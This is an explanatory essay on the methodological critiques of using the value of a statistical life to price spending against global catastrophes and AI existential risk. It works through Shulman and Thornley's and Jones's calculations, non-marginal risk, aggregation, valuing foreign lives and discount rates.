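# Applying the value of a statistical life to global catastrophes and AI risk: the methodological critiques

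## What the value of a statistical life is, and how it is used to price catastrophe

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their own risk of death. Economists express it as an amount per expected death prevented, and US agencies put it at around $10 million or more. In cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs and benefits in money, the agencies use the VSL to decide whether a vehicle standard or a pollution limit prevents enough deaths to justify its cost.

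Since 2004, a few lawyers, philosophers and economists have applied the VSL to events that could kill most or all of humanity, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and disasters caused by AI. The two main calculations are in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Both papers conclude that governments should spend far more on prevention, even if future generations count for nothing. The better-known case for preventing extinction depends on the vast number of people who might otherwise live later, and many people don't accept that it would be a loss if those people never existed. A calculation with the VSL needs only the premise that people alive now would pay to stay alive.

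### A rate, not the price of a person

Suppose that each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the cut would prevent one death on average, so their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by that person's risk reduction ($1,000 ÷ 0.0001) gives the same number.

*Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt 2020) describes the VSL as a marginal rate of substitution between wealth and the chance of survival, meaning how much wealth a person gives up per unit of risk when the change in risk is very small. Nobody in the example offers $10 million, and nobody knows whose death the money prevents. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warns that the figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.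 Most people could not raise $10 million to save themselves, and a rich parent might pay much more to save a child. A VSL of $10 million describes what people do when changes in risk are small, and anyone who wants to use it for a large change has to argue for the extension.

Most US estimates come from wages. Economists compare jobs with different death rates, adjust for other differences between the jobs and the workers, and attribute the remaining difference in pay to the danger. If one additional death per 10,000 workers a year goes with $1,000 more in annual pay, the VSL is again $10 million. Spending on smoke alarms, bike helmets and airbags offers similar evidence. Alternatively, economists ask people directly what they would pay to reduce a risk, often by about 1 in 10,000. Shulman and Thornley note that European agencies tend to rely on such surveys and American agencies on wages.

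In The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life*, James Broughel objects to using the figure even for ordinary regulation. Broughel argues that a worker choosing a job cares about a limited number of remaining years, while a society has no such limit and loses when policy buys safety now with money that would otherwise have been invested. This objection is weaker for policies that prevent extinction, because investment can't benefit future generations if there are none.

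Agencies generally apply one VSL to everybody. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that set the figure for people under 18 at twice the adult figure, but it withdrew the guidance in February 2026. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the practice of other agencies and the thin survey evidence behind the doubling. Using a single figure matters for catastrophes, which kill people of all ages, because an analyst who multiplies one VSL by a whole population gives an infant's death the same weight as a 90-year-old's.

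The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure every year for inflation and growth in real incomes, so part of the increase reflects the view that richer people will pay more for safety. The two main catastrophe calculations use lower values. Shulman and Thornley use $7 million and $11.8 million, and Jones takes $10 million as a baseline.

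### Posner and Matheny

Richard Posner, a US appeals judge and law professor, applied this method to catastrophes in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), on asteroids, particle-accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. His value per life varied widely between risks, and for asteroids he used $2 million. Insurance Journal (2017) calculated that, at this value, an impact that kills 1.5 billion people, with a yearly probability of 1 in 250,000, has an expected cost of $12 billion a year. In a talk that Reason magazine covered, Posner used $7 million a life for a bioterrorist attack on the United States. For an accelerator accident that destroys the planet, he used $50,000, arguing that willingness to pay is not proportional to the probability of death.

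*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of that accelerator risk, rejects the reduction on the grounds that the value of a life does not change with the probability of losing it. At a standard $5 million each, six billion lives are worth $30 quadrillion, a hundred times the total at Posner's $50,000. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) found the case for taking each risk more seriously persuasive but the shared framework thin and unevenly applied, a criticism the hundredfold gap supports.

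In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Jason Matheny (2007) estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level asteroid impacts and treated the benefit as the value of all future human lives. Shulman and Thornley cite that article when they warn against counting future lives as benefits while using a cost-effectiveness threshold that governments designed for present lives. A government that funded everything that passed such a test would soon spend more than most of its citizens would accept.

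### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley assess a package of measures that the US government could fund for ten years for less than $400 billion. Their itemised estimate is about $320 billion. Roughly $300 billion of that would go to defences against pandemics, including prototype vaccines, protective equipment and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. Up to $10 billion would go to measures against nuclear war, and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. They evaluate the package as a whole and do not value the AI spending separately.

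They then claim that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, where a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They picture an enormous set of worlds that resemble ours in 2025 but differ wherever we are uncertain, in proportion to the evidence. They think the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of these worlds. They call this a low bar and concede that a full defence of it would need more detail than their chapter has room for.

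The rest is arithmetic:

1. The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035. If everyone faces the same risk, an American's chance of dying in a global catastrophe, should one occur, is at least 5/9.
2. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 deaths in expectation.
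4. At $7 million per death, the benefit is about $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years divides this by 1.97 and leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost. Several of the inputs are deliberately conservative. The $7 million is the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation gave for 2021, and the 7 percent is the highest discount rate that Shulman and Thornley found in US guidance. They also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit arrives only at the end. They leave out deaths abroad and deaths in smaller catastrophes. When they count only Americans who are already alive, the benefit falls to about $517 billion, which still covers the cost.

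The margin is thinner if the analyst prices years of life instead of lives. At $100,000 per year of life in full health, Shulman and Thornley estimate a benefit of about $412 billion, barely more than the cost. American medical researchers often cite a threshold of $50,000, which would halve the benefit, and the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 has no principled basis and that nobody has updated it for inflation or income growth since the mid-1990s. They believe many of the individual measures would pass even at that threshold.

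Shulman and Thornley also run the calculation with inputs they consider more realistic. They raise the risk reduction to 0.5 percentage points, value a statistical life at the department's main 2021 figure of $11.8 million, and discount at 3 percent. The benefit becomes about $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. The higher VSL multiplies the benefit by about 1.7 and the lower discount rate by about 1.5, and both changes have some support in official guidance. The larger risk reduction multiplies the benefit by five, but Shulman and Thornley base it only on their own judgement.

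### Jones's model

Shulman and Thornley check whether one package is worth its price, while Jones looks for the best amount to spend. Jones considers only spending to reduce the existential risk from AI, which the model treats as a one-time chance that everyone dies.

At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person. US GDP per head is about $85,000, so a typical American would give up more than a year's output. This is more reasonable than it may seem, because the payment protects about 40 remaining years of life and could be spread over time. If the danger lies up to two decades away, the payment comes to about 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones also compares this with the pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a COVID-19 death rate of about 0.3 percent. Jones puts little weight on this comparison,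 since there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount.

The $100,000 buys the complete removal of a 1 percent risk, and no one knows how to sell that. Jones therefore builds a model in which a representative person divides income between consumption and safety spending. At the end of a period of some years the danger either strikes or passes for good. More safety spending lowers the chance that it strikes. The person does best to keep spending until one more dollar of consumption is worth exactly as much as the extra safety that the dollar would buy. Rearranged, that condition reads:

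s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of GDP that goes to safety, so the left-hand side is safety spending relative to consumption. The three terms on the right are:

- **η, the effectiveness of spending:** the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1 percent more. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious floor.
- **δ, the size of the risk:** 1 percent.
- **v, the value of remaining life, in years of consumption:** $10 million divided by average consumption of $56,000 a year is about 180.

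Multiplying gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. At shares this small, s and s / (1 − s) are nearly equal, so spending about 1.8 percent of GDP would be justified.

Jones's baseline result is much higher: 15.8 percent of GDP, every year for ten years. By the figure in Gilson (2026), a Stanford interview with Jones, 1 percent of US GDP is a little over $310 billion, which puts the baseline at about $4.9 trillion a year. It rests on these assumptions:

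- Without any safety spending, the chance of extinction is 1 percent, and the danger comes once, after ten years.
- Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk. Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable half, which, as Jones spells out in lecture slides from August 2025, takes the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.
- Life is worth $10 million today. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives, so Jones scales this down to $7.5 million. After discounting at about 1 percent a year, that is roughly 120 years of consumption.
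- Giving up consumption hurts more the less of it remains. (Technically, relative risk aversion is 2.)
- Future generations have no value.

The gap between 1.8 and 15.8 percent comes almost entirely from η. Under the baseline assumptions, η is 0.275 at the optimum, more than 27 times the floor of 0.01. The other two terms are smaller than in the quick version, because spending has already reduced the risk to 0.67 percent and v has dropped to about 100. The high figure therefore depends on how effectively spending reduces risk, which Jones assumes rather than estimates.

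A shortcut formula in the paper puts optimal safety spending at 40 percent of GDP a year. It multiplies half of a 1 percent risk by 120 years of consumption, which gives a willingness to pay of 60 percent of a year's GDP, then subtracts 20 percentage points because spending is imperfectly effective. Jones points out that the approximation breaks down at numbers this large. It understates how quickly further safety spending loses its effect and how much further cuts in consumption hurt. Accounting fully for both lowers the optimum to 15.8 percent.

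The result also depends on the other inputs. Halving the initial risk to 0.5 percent lowers optimal spending to 8.3 percent of GDP, as does halving the value of life to $5 million. Doubling the initial risk raises it to 23.2 percent. When Jones varies the main inputs together in simulations, optimal spending averages about 8 percent. Jones's own conclusion is less precise than these figures. He told Gilson that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now."

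### Four disputed assumptions

Shulman and Thornley's arithmetic and Jones's model share four assumptions, and critics have challenged every one of them:

- A value of life that economists measured on small personal risks, around 1 in 10,000, also applies to a much larger risk that threatens everyone at once.
- The deaths that count are those of Americans, all at the same value, with foreigners and later generations left out of the main result.
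- Preventing a death in ten years' time is worth less than preventing one today, by a fixed percentage for each year of delay.
- Someone can put a usable number on the risk of an event that has never happened, and on how far a given amount of spending would reduce it.

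## From small personal risks to the death of everyone

Economists measure the VSL on small risks, usually between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. A catastrophe that could kill everyone exposes each person to a larger risk, and everyone at once. Critics doubt that the same rate of payment applies to such a risk. They also point out that governments have never spent anywhere near that rate on such dangers.

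### The price of a larger risk reduction

The standard model behind the VSL describes a person who will either survive the year or die during it. Hammitt derives this formula from it:

VSL = (U_alive − U_dead) / (p × M_alive + (1 − p) × M_dead)

Here p is the probability of surviving the year, U_alive and U_dead are the person's well-being if they live or die, and M_alive and M_dead are the well-being that one more dollar adds in each case. U_dead need not be zero, because people care about the money they leave to others. The numerator is the well-being the person gains by surviving, and the denominator is the well-being they expect to lose by spending a dollar.

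The more safety someone buys, the less they will pay for the next bit. This is partly a wealth effect, because they have less money left, so each remaining dollar matters more to them, and the life they are protecting is a poorer one. They are also more likely to live to spend the money, which gives them another reason to keep it. Conversely, people who will probably die have little reason to save, so their VSL is higher, which is called the dead-anyway effect. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022) illustrate it with Russian roulette in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*. A rational player should pay more to go from five bullets to four than from two to one, although both payments remove one bullet.

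Hammitt calculates the payments for a person with $60,000, a VSL of $10 million and a 99 percent chance of surviving the year. The payments depend on the income elasticity of the VSL, which is the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent.

| Cut in this year's risk of death | VSL × cut | Payment, elasticity 1 | Payment, elasticity 3 | Payment, elasticity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
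| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $992 | $976 | $925 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,210 | $8,040 | $5,810 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $48,600 | $31,100 | $15,900 |

At an elasticity of 1, the person gives up about 1.7 percent of their remaining money for each further 1-in-10,000 cut in risk. The first few cuts cost almost exactly what the VSL implies, but by the hundredth, little money remains. Most estimates of the elasticity are around 1 or lower, and 3 is at the high end.

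Hammitt finds even $48,600 implausible. An American household with roughly this income spends about $54,000 a year, including $18,600 on housing and $7,200 on food, so it would have to give up nearly everything. One explanation is that people set aside part of their income for health and safety and won't spend the rest on them. If that part is a fifth, the effective elasticity is five times the usual estimate. Alternatively, the model may be right and people would spend almost all they have. In one survey Hammitt cites, respondents who imagined having a fatal disease valued a higher chance of a cure, on average, five times as much as an equal rise in their chance of avoiding bankruptcy.

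Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, nonetheless expect that people facing certain or probable death would pay far above the VSL rate to escape it. The dead-anyway effect partly supports them. If Hammitt's person has only a 50 percent chance of surviving the year, the VSL nearly doubles, to $19.8 million. But the person still has only $60,000, and spending all of it to raise the chance of survival from 50 to 60 percent amounts to $600,000 per expected death prevented. By Martin and Pindyck's figures, an average American consumes about $1.6 million in a lifetime, so hardly anyone could pay even one VSL. Their expectation makes more sense as a claim about how much people value their lives than about how much they could pay.

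A person's wealth limits what they can pay to reduce a risk but not what they can demand for accepting one, so the two amounts differ. Hammitt's equation also covers increases in risk. With the same inputs and an elasticity of 1, it implies that the person would want about $260,000 to accept an additional 1-in-100 risk of death, more than five times what they would pay to remove a risk of that size. For an additional 1-in-10 risk they would want $2.6 trillion, so in practice no offer would be enough. The lower figures suit a government that spends taxes to reduce an existing danger. If a company creates a new danger, the people exposed to it could reasonably ask for the higher figures, and the VSL would then understate the harm.

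### What this does to the two calculations

This critique has fairly little effect on Shulman and Thornley's conclusion. Their package lowers each American's risk of death by about 5.5 in 10,000 over a decade, or roughly half of 1 in 10,000 per year. At their VSL of $7 million, that is worth $3,850 per person before discounting. For someone with $60,000, Hammitt's equation lowers that value to about $3,730 at an elasticity of 1, and by only 23 percent even at an elasticity of 10. The value would have to fall by 38 percent before the package failed a cost-benefit test. Their more generous version assumes a reduction in risk five times as large and a higher VSL, so its value falls more. At an elasticity of 1, its benefit drops from $8.05 trillion to about $6.2 trillion, still more than 15 times the cost.

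The measurements for small risks are also weak. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues report that fewer than 20 percent of 405 VSL studies in an earlier review found even a statistical link between the size of the risk reduction and the amount people would pay. If respondents offer the same sum for a cut of 1 in 100,000 as for 1 in 10,000, the smaller cut produces a VSL ten times as high. This problem mainly affects surveys, whereas American agencies rely mostly on wage data.

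Jones's headline figure is more open to this criticism, because multiplying by the VSL goes wrong in cases like a $100,000 payment to remove a 1 percent risk. With $85,000 to spend (GDP per head), the person in Hammitt's model would pay about $59,000 at an elasticity of 1. They could pay more if they spread the payments over many years.

But Jones's model already accounts for the wealth effect. At the baseline optimum, where safety spending is 15.8 percent of GDP, giving up the last dollar lowers utility about 41 percent more than giving up the first. Lowering the 15.8 percent further because people would run short of money would count the same effect twice.

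The 15.8 percent has a more serious problem with its units. Over ten years, it adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. In the model, this spending lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million per life, that cut of 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of what it costs.

The mismatch seems to come from the way Jones sets up the model in the March 2025 draft. Each period lasts ten years, and so does the spending, but the value of remaining life enters as about 120 single years of consumption when it should be about 12 ten-year periods. With 12 and a 1 percent risk, the first dollar of safety spending buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At a 5 percent risk, the optimum is about 8 percent of GDP.

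Shulman and Thornley's package passes a cost-benefit test at a lower level of benefit because they assume that safety is much cheaper. They expect $400 billion to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, while in Jones's model spending a full year's GDP reduces it by 0.25 percentage points.

### Adding up a whole nation

Martin and Pindyck also warn that the VSL may not add up sensibly across a country. Multiplied by the whole population, it can easily exceed the value of the next 40 years of GDP. With Jones's figures, a VSL of $10 million and GDP of $85,000 per person, the total is about 118 years of GDP. One person in danger can draw on relatives, insurers and taxpayers, but when everyone in a country is in danger, the country has only its own output to draw on.

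This rules out treating totals such as the $30 quadrillion that *The Black Hole Case* put on the lives of everyone on Earth as amounts that anyone would pay. It is a much weaker objection to calculations about small changes in risk. The $3,850 per person in Shulman and Thornley's case is about 4.5 percent of one year's GDP per head, which a country could afford.

Martin and Pindyck's own method keeps the estimated loss from exceeding people's total consumption. They treat a death as equivalent to a large fall in consumption, and choose the size of the fall to match the VSL. If the VSL is seven times lifetime consumption and relative risk aversion is 2, death is equivalent to losing 87.5 percent of consumption. An event that kills 10 percent of the population is then as bad as a 41 percent fall in everyone's consumption, whereas multiplying the VSL by the number of deaths would give 70 percent.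 For an event that kills everyone, their method gives 87.5 percent and multiplication gives 700 percent.

Martin and Pindyck estimate that, even with this limit, society should be willing to give up more than 10 percent of its consumption permanently to eliminate major pandemics. They assume that such a pandemic occurs every 25 or 50 years on average and kills about 4 percent of the population.

### Is extinction worse than the sum of the deaths?

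Both main calculations value the loss of everyone by adding up the loss of each person. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, observes that society's actual willingness to pay may not equal that sum. Many people feel that the end of humanity would be worse than the same number of deaths spread over time, partly because of the people who would never be born, and perhaps also because everyone would die together.

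Surveys give little support to the idea that people dislike deaths more when they happen together. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed 19 studies of choices between risks to groups. It calls one risk more catastrophic than another if the expected number of deaths is the same but the deaths are more bunched together. In 13 of the studies people tended to prefer the more catastrophic risk, in three they tended to prefer the less catastrophic one, and three had mixed results. In a survey about the London Underground, for example, 67 percent of respondents thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, while 20 percent thought the single accident was worse.

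There can be good reasons for such a preference. Rheinberger and Treich recall the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must fly when one of four planes is defective. Each person's risk is the same whether they split up or travel together, but if they travel together, there is almost no chance that some of them will have to mourn the others. Fairness can be another reason. In one experiment, 52 of 53 people chose to share a limited supply of serum among 100 islanders instead of giving it all to half of them, even though sharing made a larger death toll more likely.

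Applying these findings to extinction would be a stretch. Most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 people, all the choices were hypothetical, and the respondents had to imagine themselves as social planners. Some of the results may also reflect numbness to large numbers. Rheinberger and Treich discuss legal scholar Cass Sunstein's comparison of a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with 200 certain deaths, which have the same expected toll. Sunstein thinks the larger disaster deserves priority and worries that people will neglect it because it is so unlikely.

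Hammitt's formula implies that avoiding a shared death might be worth more than avoiding a solitary one, although this is an inference and nobody has measured the effect. U_dead includes the satisfaction of leaving money to one's heirs. If the heirs die too, that satisfaction disappears, so U_dead falls, the gap between survival and death widens, and the VSL rises. Suppose that dying with living heirs is worth a tenth as much to a person as surviving, and dying without them is worth nothing. The gap then grows from 0.9 to 1 times the value of surviving, which raises the VSL by about 11 percent. Parents would also pay to keep their children alive, but an analyst who adds this amount to the children's own VSL may count the same lives twice.

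Fear could raise the figure further. During the 2003 SARS epidemic, a survey in Taiwan produced VSLs of $3 million to $12 million, which Hammitt calculates are roughly 1.5 to 6 times the values from an earlier Taiwanese survey on lung disease and lung cancer caused by air pollution. He leaves open whether the SARS values reflect considered judgement or panic. Shulman and Thornley suggest that death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic deserves a higher VSL than death in traffic because it is more unpleasant, but they don't include this in their calculation.

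### What governments actually spend

Chevalier tests the VSL against money that governments have already spent on a catastrophic risk. The United States has a programme to find and deflect asteroids, and in 2022 it changed the path of a harmless one. The calculation runs as follows:

1. An asteroid that might end civilisation strikes about once in 700,000 years. A "city-killer" strikes about once in 20,000 years, with a 2 percent chance of hitting the United States. Together, these give a yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million.
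2. Chevalier guesses that the programme has halved this risk. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000.
3. Across 340 million Americans, this prevents about 4,000 deaths in expectation.
4. The programme cost about $3 billion, on a generous estimate, which comes to roughly $0.75 million per life.

That is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. But the calculation treats a city-killer that hits the United States as if it would kill every American. If each city-killer destroyed one city, these asteroids would add very few expected deaths. Without them, the programme prevents about 2,400 deaths at $1.2 million each. If the larger asteroid killed only five-ninths of Americans, the cost per death prevented would rise to $2.2 million.

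Another of Chevalier's choices raises the implied value instead. The calculation counts only ten years of benefits, although Chevalier assumes that the programme has halved the risk permanently. Counting 30 years would divide the implied value by three. In all of these versions, the United States has paid much less per life than the VSL its own agencies use. Part of the reason may be that other countries benefit without paying.

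Critics of the VSL also complain that governments don't apply it consistently even to ordinary risks. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that the US Department of Transportation's official figure has little influence on its budget. Congress allocates most of the money to programmes other than safety, mainly highway expansion, which the commenter expects to increase road deaths.

Some of the inconsistency is in the official methods. Hammitt (2023) explains in *Consistent Valuation of a Reduction in Mortality Risk using Values per Life* that American, British and French guidance recognises values per life, per year of life and per year of healthy life. Analysts will get different answers depending on which of these they apply equally to all ages. The calculated value of a lasting reduction in risk that begins at birth or at 80 can differ from the value of one that begins at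 40 by a factor of more than ten.

Shulman and Thornley's life-year check shows how much this choice matters for catastrophes. They estimate that preventing a catastrophe that would kill every American would save Americans about 14.6 billion years of life, or roughly 44 each. At $100,000 a year, an average life is worth $4.4 million instead of $7 million, so the benefit on that measure, $412 billion, only just covers the cost.

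Even the narrow pass is doubtful, because Shulman and Thornley apply the $100,000 value of a year in full health to all years of life, including those spent ill or disabled. If the average year is worth less than 97 percent of a healthy one, the benefit drops below $400 billion. The benefit would still exceed their itemised estimate of about $320 billion if the average year is worth at least 78 percent of a healthy one.

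Low spending doesn't prove that people put a low value on their lives. Chevalier considers the possibility that the public sees extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, but also suggests that people find it hard to judge very unlikely risks, so they put little pressure on politicians. The asteroid case fits this second explanation fairly well. In a 2023 Pew survey, 60 percent of American adults said asteroid defence should be a top priority for NASA, and only 9 percent thought NASA should not do it. Few of them could have known what the programme cost or how much it reduced the risk. A worker who takes a dangerous job at least sees the pay and has some idea of the danger, so wages are better evidence of what people would pay for safety than a budget that most voters have never seen.

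## Whose lives count, and how much later lives are discounted

An event that killed everyone would kill about 24 people abroad for every American. The two main calculations nevertheless use an American VSL, and Shulman and Thornley count only American deaths. Counting everyone would raise the benefit of prevention by an amount that depends on how much the analyst values lives in poorer countries. The benefit also depends on how heavily the analyst discounts lives saved decades from now.

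### Why the VSL follows income

People with less money can spend less on safety, so the VSL is lower in poorer countries. US agencies' figures imply that an average American would pay nearly $1,000 to cut the risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. In *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019) point out that this would be much or all of a person's yearly income in lower-income countries. In Malawi, for example, income per head in 2015 was $1,120, even after adjusting for lower local prices.

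To convert a VSL from one country to another, analysts use this formula:

VSL in the new country = original VSL × (new country's income ÷ original country's income)^elasticity

The elasticity is the income elasticity of the VSL. Suppose the US VSL is $10 million and income per person in another country is one-sixth of the US level, close to the world average at market exchange rates.

| Income elasticity | VSL at one-sixth of US income |
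|---|---|
| 0.55 | $3.7 million |
| 1 | $1.7 million |
| 1.5 | $0.7 million |

The top figure is probably too high. Hammitt cites an analysis of surveys that found an elasticity of about 0.55 in richer countries but 1.0 in poorer ones. An elasticity above 1 means poorer people spend a smaller share of their income on safety, which makes sense if most of it goes to food and housing.

The evidence from poorer countries is limited. Robinson and colleagues looked for studies in 172 low- and middle-income countries and found 26 that met their criteria. These covered only 15 countries, none of which is still classified as low-income. They excluded 12 estimates as implausibly high or low. The other 15 implied elasticities between 1.1 and 2.6, averaging 1.5.

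Analysts therefore usually start with either the VSL that US agencies use or a lower one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, drew from surveys around the world. They then adjust it for income. Robinson and colleagues recommend a default elasticity of 1.5, with a minimum VSL of 20 times income per head. They also recommend trying VSLs of 100 and 160 times income per head. For a country with an income of $10,000 per head, the three methods give $0.67 million, $1 million and $1.6 million. The VSL also depends on how income is measured. India's income per head in 2015 was $6,060 after adjusting for local prices but $1,600 at exchange rates, so at an elasticity of 1 the first figure gives a VSL almost four times as high. Bojke, Costa-Font and colleagues have since built on this guidance in an interim protocol for estimating a VSL for every member state of the World Health Organization.

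### Three ways to add up the world

The cut of 0.1 percentage points that Shulman and Thornley expect from their package would prevent at least 5 million deaths worldwide. An analyst could value those deaths in three ways, shown here with the same cautious $7 million VSL and 7 percent discount rate that Shulman and Thornley use:

- **The US value for everyone** gives about $17.8 trillion, or 44 times the package's cost. But it assumes payments that most of the world could not make. A poor country that budgeted on this basis would take money from food and basic medicine, which its people may need more.
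- **A separate value for each country, adjusted for income,** gives about $3 trillion at an elasticity of 1. The objection is moral: an American's death then counts six times as much as the death of someone with an average world income. At an elasticity of 1.5, it counts more than 400 times as much as a death in a country with an income of $1,000 per head.
- **One world average for everyone** also gives about $3 trillion. It treats people equally but fits hardly any country. It is far below what Americans already pay for road safety and far above what Malawians could afford.

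The last two totals are equal because everyone faces the same risk, so multiplying the average value by the number of people gives the same result as adding up the individual values. They differ only when a policy protects some countries more than others. For extinction, the moral objection to income-adjusted values therefore changes the total only if it leads the analyst to use the US value for everyone. Even at an elasticity of 1.5, the total is at least $1.2 trillion, about three times the cost of the package.

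The effect on Jones's result is different, because Jones expresses optimal spending as a share of GDP. That share depends on the value of life relative to income. At an elasticity of 1, this ratio is the same everywhere, so every country facing the same risk should spend the same share. At 1.5, the ratio falls from 160 in the United States to 67 in a country with an income of $10,000 per head. Jones's optimal share drops steeply as this ratio falls, so poorer countries would have a weaker reason to contribute.

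### Who pays

Shulman and Thornley's package passes a cost-benefit test even if the United States pays for all of it and the test counts only the benefits to Americans, who are about 4 percent of humanity.

Some measures are too expensive for the United States to fund alone but can be worth funding jointly with other countries. Shulman and Thornley imagine one that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Americans would gain only $646 billion, so the United States would lose by paying for it alone. With income-adjusted values and an elasticity of 1, Americans receive about 22 percent of a worldwide benefit of $3 trillion. If every country paid in proportion to its benefit, the United States would spend about $220 billion to get its $646 billion.

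In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh describes human survival as a global public good. If one country lowers the risk of extinction, every country is safer, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Chevalier raises the same problem for Jones's use of COVID spending as a benchmark. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mainly protected themselves, and governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first, whereas a country that prevents an AI catastrophe cannot keep the benefit to itself.

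Free-riding blocks measures that are worth their cost to the world but not to any single country. For a cut of 0.1 percentage points, those measures cost between about $646 billion and $3 trillion. Free-riding does not reduce the $646 billion, because that figure never included benefits to foreigners.

Chevalier's other concern does threaten the American benefit. If the United States restricts AI development, countries that care more about the immediate economic gains may speed up their own and raise the risk again. Shulman and Thornley's package would fail if such reactions undid more than 38 percent of its effect. That seems unlikely for the package as a whole, because very little of the money goes to AI. The concern is more serious for a policy that relies on slowing AI in one country. Safety research is less vulnerable, because Americans are also safer when foreign developers use the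 results for free.

### What US guidance says

Circular A-4 is the guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives federal agencies. In the 2003 version, OMB told agencies to use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. In November 2023, OMB replaced both rates with 2 percent and gave agencies more room to count benefits abroad.

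The 2 percent discount rate is based on government bond yields. In OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023), the yield after inflation averages 1.7 percent over 30 years, and OMB adds 0.3 percentage points to switch to a different measure of inflation. The revision used lower rates for very distant effects, falling from 2 percent for effects up to 2079 to 1.1 percent for effects between 2164 and 2172, according to a summary on the American Economic Association's website.

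President Trump's Executive Order 14192 told OMB to revoke the revised Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version, as quoted in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by the advocacy group EDGI. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB did so in February 2025.

Economists had disagreed about the global view before the revocation. Blomquist, who reviewed the 2023 draft, argued that the main estimate should cover US citizens and residents. Blomquist accepted that Americans might pay something for a global count if it made international agreements more likely, but thought this value would depend on uncertain negotiations and compliance. On the other side, Shulman and Thornley point to the Biden administration's estimate of the harm from carbon dioxide, which included harm to people abroad. Including that harm changed the cost-benefit balance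 for decisions on power plants and vehicle fuel efficiency.

Because the 2023 revision is no longer in force, a proposal to a US agency is safer if it counts only American lives. Shulman and Thornley's package passes a cost-benefit test on that count at the discount rates in both versions. Its benefit is $646 billion at 7 percent, about $945 billion at 3 percent and about $1.04 trillion at 2 percent.

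### Ten years or a hundred

The choice of rate matters much more when the benefit is further away. The table shows the number by which discounting divides a benefit.

| Delay | 2 percent | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 30 years | 1.8 | 2.4 | 7.6 |
| 100 years | 7.2 | 19 | 868 |

Discounting at the highest official rate only halves the value of a benefit ten years away. If an AI catastrophe is likely within a decade or so, the choice of discount rate will therefore rarely determine whether prevention is worth its cost. The choice matters much more for benefits a hundred years away, whose present value is 45 times as large at 3 percent as at 7 percent.

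The discount rate can decide whether Shulman and Thornley's package is worth its cost. The package would cost $400 billion, and its benefit before discounting is $1.27 trillion. The benefit would still cover the cost if it arrived within about 17 years at a 7 percent rate, 39 years at 3 percent or 58 years at 2 percent. A similar package against a danger a century away would cost more than its discounted benefit at all three rates.

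That comparison holds the VSL fixed, although people will probably be richer in the future and willing to pay more for safety. Robinson and colleagues recommend raising the VSL in line with expected income. If incomes grow by 2 percent a year and the elasticity is 1, the VSL also grows by 2 percent a year and offsets part of the discount. At a 3 percent discount rate, a delay of a hundred years divides the benefit by 2.7 instead of 19. At 7 percent, the divisor falls from 868 to about 120. The effect is smaller over ten years, with the package's benefit rising from $646 billion to about $787 billion.

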